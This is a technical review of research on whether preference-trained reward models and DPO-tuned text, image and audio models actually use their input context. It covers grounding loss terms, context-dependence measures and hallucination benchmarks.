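In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, using 161,000 pairs from the Anthropic dialogues. They first examined its attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the network's representation of another. The model computes the reward from the last token, so they measured how that token's attention was distributed.

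Special tokens, which mark where the conversation and the answer begin and end, received 60 to 89% of the attention, depending on the layer. The conversation received 5 to 22%, and Dou and colleagues conclude that the model neglects it. But the answer received only 6 to 20%, so these figures don't show a preference for the answer over the conversation. One of the special tokens also comes between the two and, in this kind of network, can carry information from the conversation.

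Dou and colleagues also report that the model paid more attention to the conversation when it judged a pair correctly. But the values they plot sum to about one within the conversation, so they show how attention was distributed across the conversation, not how much the conversation received. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (2025) likewise links the decisions of a reward model trained on these dialogues to misallocated attention.

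Dou and colleagues tested this more directly by deleting text from the start of the conversation and leaving the answers intact. The model picked the better answer in 72.0% of validation pairs with the full conversation, 71.9% with half of it deleted, 68.5% with 90% of the tokens deleted, and 61.8% with 97% deleted. Guessing gives 50%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing with almost the whole conversation deleted.

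Some of this is harmless, because the tokens that remain are the last ones, which usually contain the user's latest request. When GPT-4o marked the segments that mattered for judging the answers, they were most common towards the end. A model that relies on the final question can do without the earlier turns, and the steep drop between 90% and 97% is consistent with this.

A stronger result comes from RPR, a dataset that puts the same question in two scenarios that reverse which answer is preferred. The reward model failed to change its preference in 81% of cases. A reward based only on the response would have failed in all of them. The model had trained only on the Anthropic dialogues, so the test measures what it learned from ordinary data, not what it could have learned from examples with reversed preferences.

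*Poolwise* seems to contradict this, since whether a response came with its own prompt affected reward-model scores more than anything else. But an unrelated prompt changes the whole topic, while an RPR scenario keeps the question and changes which answer suits it. Dou and colleagues give an example of a conversation they edited by hand. In the original, a user planning a plant-based diet asks for tips, and the answer recommends preparing meals in advance and consulting a nutritionist. In the edited version, the user asks how to reduce their environmental impact instead. The reward for the same answer fell only from 3.06 to 2.91. Both conversations mention plant-based eating, which may explain why the reward changed so little.

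### Tying the reward to the context

Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, adds two attention terms to the reward model's loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\big[Z_w + Z_l\big] + \frac{\gamma}{2}\big[J_w + J_l\big]$$

$Z$ is the average attention from the last token to the relevant parts of the conversation, and $J$ measures how unevenly that attention is spread. Without $J$, the model can raise $Z$ by concentrating its attention on a few tokens. The method computes both terms once with the chosen answer and once with the rejected one. The weights are $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. To find the relevant parts, a language model such as GPT-4o receives the whole conversation and both answers, along with one tenth of the conversation at a time, and labels that tenth as relevant or not.

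On four test sets unlike the training data, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. The effect was clearer in policies trained against the reward. GPT-4o preferred summaries from policies trained with AttnRM in 62% of comparisons, and summaries from policies trained with the ordinary reward model in 29%. For answers to requests for help, the figures were 38% and 22%. The rest were ties. In the diet example, AttnRM's reward fell from 2.89 to 1.57 after the edit.

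The attention terms reward attention to the conversation equally for the chosen and the rejected answer, so they still don't require the preference to depend on it. A model could attend more to the conversation and keep ranking answers by their tone.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, include dependence on the context in the loss. They trace the problem to pairs in which an answer's quality depends only weakly on its context. For example, a clear, complete answer beats a garbled one after almost any question. Training on such pairs makes a reward model more likely to ignore the context, which lowers its accuracy. The deletion test suggests that these pairs are common in the Anthropic dialogues, at least when the context is the earlier turns.

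DARM adds a term that increases the conditional mutual information between the context $X$ and the predicted reward $R$, given the response $Y$:

$$I(X; R \mid Y) = H(R \mid Y) - H(R \mid X, Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the reward once the response is known. Suppose "It closes at 6 pm" appears equally often with two library notices. If its reward is 1 with one notice and 0 with the other, the mutual information is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the reward is the same with both, the mutual information is zero, as it is for every reward that depends only on the response.

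Liu and colleagues report more accurate scores than strong baselines, on data both like and unlike the training set, and better policies after RLHF. But the term by itself favours any dependence on the context, even a useless one such as a bonus for notices printed in capitals. The model has to learn the right kind of dependence from the preference labels, and the pairs that cause the problem contain little information about it.

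Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reason that if an answer addresses its prompt, the prompt should be recoverable from the answer. They gathered 20,000 prompts with four answers each and trained a decoder to map each answer to Llama 3 8B's internal representation of the prompt. Answers to the same prompt share what the prompt asked for but differ in length and tone, so the decoder should learn to disregard these differences. Its squared error, $s(x,y)$, is low when it can recover the prompt's representation from the answer.

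In 300 test pairs, the decoder gave the chosen answer a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite of it 87.7% of the time. It gave the chosen answer a lower error than the rejected one 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score adds something the preference labels lack. It also means that recovering the prompt is a poor test of whether an answer is right. For example, "It closes at 6 pm on Friday" and "It closes at 8 pm" both reveal a question about closing times, but only one agrees with the notice.

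The error enters the loss as an offset to the margin:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The decoder stays frozen, so the offset is a fixed number for each pair. If the prompt is easier to recover from the chosen answer and the offset is −0.5, the reward model needs a margin of 1.5 to reach the loss that a margin of 1 would give without the offset. If the reward model could represent any function, it would learn its usual reward minus $k$ times the error.

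With Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, this raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 83.2% to 86.8%. The gains came from reasoning and difficult chat, while safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. A refusal of a harmful request can look off topic, so Lu and colleagues don't apply the offset to the most extreme 7% of pairs. They also compared long rewrites that stayed on topic with ones that drifted slightly. The ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic version exactly half the time, while the new model preferred it 64.2% of the time. As in the diet example, the ordinary model missed a small mismatch between question and answer.

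### Context use before and after DPO

Tests on policies give less reason for concern. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tracked Llama and OLMo models of 1 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. In two of their three test sets, the passages contradict known facts, and an answer counts as correct only if it follows the passage. Llama 3.2 1B, which they trained themselves on general-purpose data, stayed at roughly 80 to 90% accuracy on these two sets throughout supervised fine-tuning and DPO. If DPO on ordinary pairs had taught the model to ignore its input, its accuracy should have fallen sharply.

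They mainly asked which passages a model uses. For each feature of a passage, such as its length, they calculated how well the feature separates the examples the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. During supervised fine-tuning, all the models came to use a passage more readily when it was short, fluent and worded like the question.

DPO then largely removed these tendencies in Llama 3.2 1B, but in Llama 3.1 8B it strengthened the tendency to use passages worded like the question. The two models had trained on different preference data. In the 8B model's data, chosen answers scored 0.192 for vocabulary shared with the query, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rejected answers scored 0.161. In the 1B model's data, the scores were 0.158 and 0.150, a gap about a quarter as large. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute DPO's effect to such differences between chosen and rejected answers.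 Reinforcement learning mostly preserved the direction of the effect.

The evidence for this explanation is mainly a comparison of two datasets across models of different sizes. The explanation also links the wording of answers in training to the wording of passages in the tests, and the pattern was less consistent on the third test set, where models check claims. Still, the explanation fits the form of the loss, which lets the policy learn only from differences between the two answers.

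### Training a model to follow a passage

DPO can also make a model rely much more on its input. This matters for systems that look up documents before answering, because a document may be more recent than the model's training data. *Context-DPO* (2024) introduced ConFiQA, a set of questions with passages that contradict what models have memorised. In each preference pair, the chosen answer follows the passage and the rejected one gives the memorised fact. If the passage says that the capital of Australia is Perth, the chosen answer is Perth and the rejected one is Canberra.

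Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained the same starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with nine recipes. One was DPO on 4,500 ConFiQA pairs, and three used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other five used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each input and reinforces those scoring above the group's average.

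Their main test uses CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They selected the 1,089 facts that the starting model completed correctly without help. They then put a false version in front of each one, as in "The capital of Australia is Perth. The capital of Australia is", and recorded whether the model continued with Perth or Canberra. The update rate is the number of continuations that follow the context, divided by the number that follow either the context or memory.

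| Training recipe | Update rate on CounterFact |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.8% |
| GRPO, five variants | 56.3–59.5% |
| SFT without conflicting passages | 58.3% |
| SFT on conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant passages | 60.2% |
| SFT on mostly conflicting passages | 62.0% |
| DPO on ConFiQA pairs | 64.6% |

The DPO gain persisted across four training runs with different random seeds, averaging 9.2 percentage points. The change was far larger on ConFiQA itself. Gupta and Gupta trained five models of up to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, and DPO raised their update rates from 36–59% to 94–98%. If DPO generally tended to make models ignore their input, it could not produce such results.

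The recipes differ in their data as well as their loss, so the comparison does not establish that DPO is the best method for this purpose. DPO trained on thousands of pairs about this kind of conflict, whereas four of the five GRPO variants trained on ordinary questions. For 61% of the GRPO training questions, all the sampled answers earned the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Gupta and Gupta limit their claim to the recipes they tested and cite other work in which reinforcement learning improved models' use of evidence by rewarding it directly.

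The near-perfect rates also apply only to questions like those in the training data. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test with false passages, DPO raised the 1.5B model's rate from 68.4% to 71.6%. The rates also depend on the scoring, because the update rate leaves out responses that don't settle on either answer. When a language model judged a sample of the responses, the proportion following the passage on ConFiQA rose from 46% to 70% after training, which is a large gain but well below the near-perfect update rates.

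### Turning up an existing ability

Gupta and Gupta also examined what DPO had changed inside the model. They disabled each of its 336 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) in turn and listed the eight that mattered most for choosing the answer in the context over the memorised one. Seven of the eight were the same before and after DPO. A control task, recalling facts without a passage, depended on eight entirely different heads.

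They then looked for a direction in the starting model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They averaged the activations for questions on which the model followed the passage, and subtracted the average for questions on which it followed memory. On 137 questions, adding this vector to the starting model's activations raised the proportion of answers that followed the passage from 46.7% to 56.9%. DPO raised it to 75.9%. Subtracting a larger multiple of the vector from the DPO-trained model's activations lowered the proportion to 42.5%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it to 70.1%.

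Most of the improvement came early. The update rate on ConFiQA reached 93% after 160 of 800 training steps, and the direction barely rotated during the whole run. Gupta and Gupta conclude that DPO mainly strengthens mechanisms already present in the instruction-tuned model they started from. They acknowledge that finding one stable direction and one set of heads doesn't rule out new computation elsewhere.

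Their conclusion fits the formula for the best policy, in which training reweights the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model can already read a passage, DPO only has to change how often the model answers from the passage rather than from memory. Pairs that favoured memorised answers could presumably make it answer from memory more often.

### Can the answers alone reveal the label?

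The results from reward models and from DPO are compatible once we ask how much the input is worth to the loss. Let $L$ be the label, which records which of the answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ won. With unlimited data, the lowest expected loss for a predictor that sees only the answers is the entropy $H(L \mid Y_1, Y_2)$. A predictor that also sees the input $X$ can reach $H(L \mid X, Y_1, Y_2)$. The most that training can gain from the input is the difference:

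$$H(L \mid Y_1, Y_2) - H(L \mid X, Y_1, Y_2) = I(L; X \mid Y_1, Y_2)$$

If the input always settles which answer is better, it adds 0.693 nats of information about the label for balanced reversals such as the two library notices, but only 0.056 nats when the answers alone predict the label with 99% certainty. Training on a dataset full of polished answers paired with clumsy ones therefore does little to make a model connect the preference to the input, however capable the model is.

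The ConFiQA pairs are better in this respect, because neither politeness nor length distinguishes Perth from Canberra. But the rejected answer is the one the model has memorised, so the model can fit the pairs without using the passage, by learning to prefer whatever contradicts its memory. A policy that had learned this rule would still do well on the tests, because once Canberra is made less likely, the reference model's next most likely answer is usually the one in the passage.

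In Gupta and Gupta's experiments, the starting model's log-probabilities predicted fairly well which answers DPO would change, and the changes fell mostly where the memorised answer had only a small lead. A uniform push against memorised answers would produce that pattern, but so would a greater reliance on passages. HotpotQA is a partial check because its passages are truthful, so a rule against memorised answers should lower scores there. DPO left the 1.5B model's score for overlap with the correct answer almost unchanged, at 0.444 compared with 0.442. The score fell from 0.566 to 0.536 for the 3B model and by 0.095 for Llama 3.2 3B, so the larger models may have learned some of the rule or lost some skill at the task.

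Adding pairs with truthful passages, in which Canberra is the chosen answer, would remove this shortcut, just as the two library notices rule out a response-only reward. A developer can check other datasets for similar shortcuts by training a model on the pairs without their inputs, as researchers have done with image models by removing the images. If that model still ranks new pairs well above chance, the labels can be predicted from the answers alone, and DPO on the full data can reduce much of its loss without using the input.

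## How do added loss terms make a model use the image it is asked about?

Image models, which join an image encoder to a language model, provide the clearest test of whether preference training uses the input. If the library notice is a photograph, a researcher can remove it without changing the question or either answer, whereas removing a text prompt usually removes the question too. The best-known fault of these models is hallucination, which means describing something that the image doesn't show.

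### Training with the pictures removed

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train one copy of Bunny-v1.0-3B, an image model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs and another copy on the same pairs with every image removed. They tested both on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about images, with GPT-4 scoring each answer from 0 to 6. The copy trained without images scored about the same as the other, or slightly higher.

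Wang and colleagues call this unconditional preference and conclude that DPO may disregard the image. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the images in the training pairs added nothing this test could measure. Both copies started from a model that could already read images, and training may have left that ability intact. Ordinary DPO also raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement to which the images could have contributed. On the larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B, ordinary DPO lowered the score from 2.19 to 2.14.

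### One answer under two images

Their remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. Write $v$ for the image, $v'$ for a degraded version of it and $q$ for the question:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(v,q,y_w)-\hat r(v,q,y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(\hat r(v,q,y_w)-\hat r(v',q,y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(\hat r(v,q,y_w)-\delta\big)$$

The middle term is a grounding term, which ties the preference to the input. For the same question and answer, it encourages a higher implicit reward with the true image than with the degraded one. By default, the degraded image is a random crop covering less than 20% of the original. In the library example, training should give "It closes at 6 pm on Friday" a higher implicit reward when the Friday line is visible than when the crop has cut it off. The last term is an anchor, like those in text models. With $\delta = 0$, it penalises the policy for making the chosen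 answer less likely than the reference model does.

The table gives the results for Bunny. Object HalBench measures how many image descriptions mention an object that isn't there.

| Loss | MMHalBench score | Hallucinated answers, MMHalBench | Hallucinated descriptions, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO + anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO + image term | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
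| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image term alone adds 0.22 to the MMHalBench score and the anchor alone adds 0.08, but together they add 0.68. One plausible reason is that the image term, like DPO itself, allows likelihood displacement, which the anchor discourages.

About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHalBench comes from one of the eight question types, in which the question assumes something false about the image. The score on these questions rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. The model has to use the image to tell that the assumption is false, so this is good evidence that it relies on the image more, although a general habit of doubting the question would also raise the score. On AMBER, which tests image descriptions, the share of descriptions with hallucinations fell from 58.9% with DPO to 37.7% with mDPO, but the share of objects in the image that were mentioned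 also fell, from 74.1% to 67.4%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from mDPO's descriptions saying less.

### Measuring what the context adds

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, propose a direct measure. Let $m(x)$ be the margin under the full input and $m(x')$ the margin for the same two answers under a degraded input. The Contextual Preference Gain is the difference:

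$$\text{CPG}(x,x') = m(x) - m(x')$$

If the policy has learned a reward that depends only on the response, the two margins are equal and the gain is zero. A positive gain means that training has strengthened the preference more with the context than without it.

Their inputs contain an image, a question and an auxiliary caption that correctly describes part of the scene. In the main experiments, the degraded input keeps the image but drops the caption, so most of their evidence is about whether a model uses text that accompanies the image. Only a smaller experiment degrades the image itself.

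Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-Instruct-2B, a 2024 model, with three methods: DPO, a length-regularised version of DPO, and SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of the answer. When they computed the gain on 2,000 training examples, the values clustered tightly around zero for all three methods. They call this context blindness. Across a wider set of models, those with a higher gain hallucinated less on both Object HalBench and AMBER.

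An invented example shows what a gain of zero does and doesn't mean. The table gives log-probabilities for the two library answers, with and without the photograph. The margins use $\beta = 0.1$.

| | With photo: 6 pm, 8 pm | Without photo: 6 pm, 8 pm | Margin with photo | Margin without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20, −22 | −24, −22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | −18, −25 | −22, −25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
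| Policy B | −18, −25 | −25, −23 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both policies have the same DPO loss, 0.474. Policy A has raised the 6 pm answer and lowered the 8 pm answer by the same amounts whether or not it has the photograph. Without the photograph, it still prefers 6 pm by about 20 to 1, and that preference is a guess. Policy B prefers 6 pm only when it has the photograph, and otherwise leans towards 8 pm, as the reference model did.

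But policy A does use the photograph, which raises the log-probability of its 6 pm answer by 4, just as it does for the reference model. The gain is measured relative to the reference model, so it is zero for any policy that uses the context exactly as much as before training, including the reference model itself. The clustering around zero therefore shows that DPO barely changed how much these models use the caption, not that they ignore it.

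### The link to mutual information

The same subtraction appears when the gain is written in terms of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the context raises the log-probability of one particular answer:

$$\text{pmi}_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x')}$$

Substituting the implicit rewards into the gain and grouping the terms by answer gives

$$\text{CPG}(x,x') = \beta\Big[\big(\text{pmi}_\theta(y_w)-\text{pmi}_\theta(y_l)\big)-\big(\text{pmi}_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\text{pmi}_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

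For policy B, the photograph raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 7 and lowers that of the rejected one by 2, a gap of 9. The reference model's gap is 4, so the gain is $0.1 \times (9 - 4) = 0.5$.

The average of pointwise mutual information over contexts and the answers a model writes is the conditional mutual information between answer and context. The gain favours only dependence that helps the chosen answer over the rejected one, unlike DARM's mutual-information term for text reward models.

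The equivalence with mutual information is only approximate, though. It is exact only if the model's probabilities without the caption equal the average of its probabilities with a caption, taken over all the captions it might have received, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

### Three losses in C²-DPO

Ko and colleagues' method, Context-Calibrated DPO (C²-DPO), aims for the ordering $m(x) > m(x') > 0$. The chosen answer should win without the extra context and win by more with it. The loss has a part for each requirement:

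$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C}^2\text{-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m(x)\big)\;-\;\lambda_c\log\sigma\big(m(x)-m(x')\big)\;-\;\lambda_u\log\sigma\big(m(x')\big)$$

The $\lambda_c$ term rewards the gain. With this term alone, the model can reduce the loss by getting worse on the degraded input, because the term's gradient there lowers the probability of the chosen answer and raises that of the rejected one. The $\lambda_u$ term, which is the DPO loss on the degraded input, counters this.

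The two added terms conflict because, for a fixed margin under the full input, any increase in the gain reduces the margin under the degraded input by the same amount. In the library example, policy A has a $\lambda_u$ loss of 0.474 and a gain loss of 0.693, and policy B has the reverse. With the weights that Ko and colleagues chose for Qwen2-VL, $\lambda_c = 0.5$ and $\lambda_u = 0.3$, policy B has the lower total loss, 0.919 compared with 0.963. Their weights for LLaVA, $\lambda_c = 0.3$ and $\lambda_u = 0.5$, would favour policy A, which guesses. The conflict is less of a problem when the degraded input lacks only a caption, because the model can still find the right answer in the image.

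The table gives the percentage of responses containing hallucinations.

| Training | LLaVA-v1.5-7B: Object HalBench | AMBER | Qwen2-VL-2B: Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 35.5 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| DPO without captions | 27.4 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 39.9 |
| DPO with captions | 5.9 | 14.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| + gain term only | 5.9 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
| + degraded-input term only | 7.1 | 15.9 | 3.3 | 22.5 |
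| + both (C²-DPO) | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1.6 | 16.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from putting captions into the training inputs. For LLaVA, this cuts the share of hallucinated responses on Object HalBench from 27.4% to 5.9%, and the added loss terms lower it by about one more percentage point. Ko and colleagues report relative reductions in Qwen2-VL's hallucination rate of 36% for responses and 60% for mentioned objects. The 36% figure is correct, but the rate for objects fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a reduction of 38%.

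Neither added term helps alone, which is consistent with their opposing effects. The combination is also sensitive to its weights. With $\lambda_c = 0.1$, the rate on Object HalBench is 7.4% for LLaVA and 4.1% for Qwen2-VL, both worse than DPO with captions. Ko and colleagues chose the weights using results on Object HalBench, so the scores on that test probably overstate the method's performance somewhat.

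The terms also work with other losses. They cut the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 3.4% to 1.7% when added to the length-regularised version of DPO, and from 3.9% to 3.3% when added to SimPO. Scores on three general tests barely changed. Accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests for fine visual misreadings, rose from 51.55% to 52.08% for Qwen2-VL but fell from 47.48% to 47.03% for LLaVA.

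Damaged captions made results much worse. When Ko and colleagues masked the training captions at random with a probability of 0.5, the rate for Qwen2-VL rose to 13.0% with DPO and 8.4% with C²-DPO. The added terms helped most in this setting, but both rates are worse than the 6.0% that DPO reached without captions.

### Penalising an answer for the wrong image

The terms so far reward the chosen answer for fitting its image. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for an answer paired with the wrong image. Each training example contains two images that differ in a small but important detail, and two answers, each correct for a different image. The images could be, for example, two library notices with different closing times.

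Write $\rho(y \mid v)$ for the log-ratio $\log\pi_\theta(y \mid v,q)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,q)$, and $\varnothing$ for no image. For an answer $y$ with matching image $v$ and mismatched image $\tilde v$, the two terms are

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y \mid v)-\rho(y \mid \varnothing)]\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y \mid \varnothing)-\rho(y \mid \tilde v)]\big)$$

The matching term raises an answer's probability with its own image, relative to its probability with no image. The contradiction term lowers the answer's probability with the other image. Training applies both terms to both answers, so "It closes at 8 pm" becomes more likely with one notice and less likely with the other. A preference between the two answers that ignores the image cannot satisfy both terms. The full loss also includes the ordinary DPO loss and mDPO's image term.

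On LLaVA-v1.6-7B, ordinary DPO on these data left hallucinations in 51 of the 96 MMHalBench answers. Adding the image term reduced this to 44, and also adding the matching and contradiction terms reduced it to 31. Using those two terms with neither of the other terms gave 33, so they account for most of the effect on this test. On the 300 descriptions in Object HalBench, they made almost no difference, with 21 hallucinated responses compared with 22. Li and colleagues removed the matching and contradiction terms only together, so their results don't show whether the suppression contributed to the improvement.

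*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats chosen and rejected answers differently. For chosen answers, it encourages the model to use visual details that it is uncertain about and has so far neglected. For rejected answers, it softens the penalty on tokens that depend strongly on the image, since some of them may describe the image correctly. In the paper's ablation, the change for chosen answers produced a large improvement over DPO, and the softer penalty added a smaller one.

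### Building the grounding into the pairs

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a grounding term with preference pairs that the model generates from altered images. For each question, an attention map locates the region of the image that the model relies on most. The model writes the chosen answer from the image plus a crop of that region, and the rejected answer from the image with the region erased, so the difference between the answers comes from the visual input. This method needs no human labels, but it assumes that the model already attends to the right region.

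The calibration loss then compares the image plus crop, $v^+$, with the erased image, $v^-$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v^+)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v^-)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid v^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid v^-)}\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues connect this loss to the mutual information between the chosen answer and the visual features. The loss resembles C²-DPO's gain term, except that its part for the rejected answer uses only the frozen reference model, so that part is a fixed number. Training can therefore change how much the chosen answer depends on the region, but not how much the rejected one does.

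On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO with human-labelled pairs reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with hallucinations from 36.4% to 34.5%, and P²-DPO reduced it to 26.7%. Removing the calibration loss raised the share by 3.8 points, but the ablation lists the full method at 29.3%, which is 2.6 points higher than the main result. P²-DPO helped the newer Qwen2.5-VL models less, reducing the share from 29.0% to 24.9% for the 7B version and from 39.1% to 38.2% for the 3B version.

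Groc-PO relies on its data and has no term that compares two inputs. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Groc-PO*, argue that a wrong final answer often begins with an object misread earlier. They therefore built three preference pairs for each of 5,733 images. In the first, the model lists the objects and their attributes. In the second, it describes the scene or answers a question about it, and in the third it answers a question that needs reasoning. Each later prompt includes the earlier questions with their chosen answers. The loss is DPO with a weight on each pair:

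$$-\big(1+\alpha(s-1)\big)\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^{\eta}\,\log\sigma(m)$$

Here $s$ is the stage, from 1 to 3, and $m$ is the margin. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\eta = 2$, the reasoning stage counts 1.5 times as much as the first. The factor that depends on the margin falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.014 at a margin of 2, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly count for very little.

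Groc-PO raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's MMHalBench score from 2.01 to 2.76. DPO on the same pairs, without the earlier questions and answers or the weights, reached only 2.17. Zheng and colleagues credit the staged context for this difference, but restoring the earlier questions and answers while keeping the ordinary DPO loss raised the score only to 2.24. The staged context alone therefore explains 0.07 of the 0.59-point difference, and the rest depends on the weights. The result is sensitive to these weights, since raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 lowers the score to 2.40.

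This loss allows a reward that depends only on the response. In the later stages, the model can also take facts from the earlier answers in its prompt instead of from the image.

### From images to sound

*Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Cosgrove, Grace and Wang, 2026) applies mDPO's loss to Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, which answers questions about recordings. It replaces mDPO's cropped image with a recording degraded in one of five ways: silencing it, reversing it, adding noise, masking stretches of time or masking frequency bands.

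On multiple-choice questions from a 2025 audio challenge, accuracy rose from 56.0% to between 66.6% and 67.4%, depending on which of the five degradations was used. Using three of them for every recording raised accuracy to 70.0% but tripled the number of training examples. On a yes-or-no test of whether a sound occurs, accuracy rose from 55.6% to as much as 83.0%. A method that requires no training and contrasts clean and degraded recordings when the model answers reached 76.7%.

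These increases compare mDPO with an untrained model, so they include any gain from training on such questions. The ablation, which used validation data with silence as the degraded input, gives a better estimate of how much the grounding term contributed. Accuracy was 71.4% with the full loss, 68.9% without the grounding term, and 64.0% without the anchor.

In the image experiments, by contrast, removing the grounding term did more harm than removing the anchor. The form of the answers may explain the difference. When the answer is a single letter, an anchor that raises the probability of the chosen answer is close to ordinary supervised training on the correct option. Cosgrove and colleagues don't report results for plain DPO, so the combined effect of the two added terms is unknown.

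### How to damage an image

A grounding term teaches the model whatever distinguishes the full input from the degraded one. Wang and colleagues trained Bunny with several kinds of degraded image. It hallucinated in 27.0% of Object HalBench descriptions when trained with crops of less than 20%, 33.7% with crops of 20 to 50%, and 40.7% with unrelated images. They explain that an unrelated image is too easy to tell apart from the right one.

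Li and colleagues object that crops and noise mostly teach a model to recognise damage. A policy could satisfy mDPO's image term by making every ordinary answer less likely whenever the image looks damaged, without using the image's content. C²-DPO's gain doesn't reward this, because lowering the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers equally leaves the margin between them unchanged. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by using matched images, neither of which is damaged.

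*VEPO* (2026) damages the image more selectively. It scores the parts of an image by the attention they receive when the question is in English, blacks out the highest-scoring ones and trains the model to prefer the correct answer with the original image. Ideally, this removes only the evidence the answer depends on, such as the Friday line in the library photograph, and leaves the rest of the scene intact. But a black patch is still a visible sign of damage, and the method depends on the attention scores finding the evidence. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) also trains on preferences between stronger and weaker visual evidence, and reports from an ablation on LLaVA-NeXT that these preferences make the model rely less on language priors.

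C²-DPO did worse when the degraded input altered the image rather than the caption. On AMBER, Qwen2-VL hallucinated in 16.1% of responses when the degraded input lacked the caption, 18.2% when it lacked the image, and 18.1% when the image was noisy. The rate was 17.5% for DPO with captions and neither added term. Ko and colleagues reason that degrading the image weakens the contrast because the image is the main evidence. The $\lambda_u$ term may also contribute, because when the image is missing, it trains the model to prefer the right answer from the question and caption alone.

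The methods also differ in how they train a model to respond to a poor image. mDPO lowers the chosen answer's implicit reward under the degraded image relative to the true one. P²-DPO also trains on noisy images, but teaches the model to keep preferring the better answer. Either approach can be appropriate, depending on what the damage has removed. The model should still answer 6 pm if the notice is blurred but legible, but it would only be guessing if the Friday line were gone.

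### The extra computation

For each pair, DPO needs the policy's log-probability for two combinations of input and answer. mDPO needs three, C²-DPO four and Li and colleagues' loss six, so training takes correspondingly more compute. The reference model's log-probabilities can still be computed in advance if the degraded inputs stay fixed.

Groc-PO avoids these additional passes. Zheng and colleagues measured only 3% more training time per example than for DPO, but Groc-PO uses three examples for each image. Much of the work comes before training, when GPT-4o writes and checks answers and three reviewers spend about 57 hours each auditing and making corrections. P²-DPO needs no reviewers, but the model must first write several answers to each question, including one generated by a method that compares two versions of the image at every token.

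### Does the model look or guess?

A lower hallucination rate can come from better use of the image, but also from shorter descriptions or better guesses about what such images usually contain. Zhang and colleagues tested image use more directly with questions about text in photographs, where the location of the answer is known. They divided the average attention inside the region containing the answer by the average outside it. The ratio was 14.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15.6 after DPO and 18.7 after P²-DPO. The attention result alone would prove little, but accuracy also improved after P²-DPO. Among questions with a high ratio, it was 66.3% before training, 65.7% after DPO and 70.1% after P²-DPO.

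A simpler check is to test the trained model without the image. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports this test for supervised fine-tuning, with and without extra contrastive and ranking loss terms.

| Training | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 39.2% | 9.3 |
| Correct answers only | 51.3% | 45.2% | 6.1 |
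| + contrastive term | 51.8% | 45.4% | 6.4 |
| + ranking term | 52.7% | 45.6% | 7.1 |
| + both | 51.5% | 45.2% | 6.3 |

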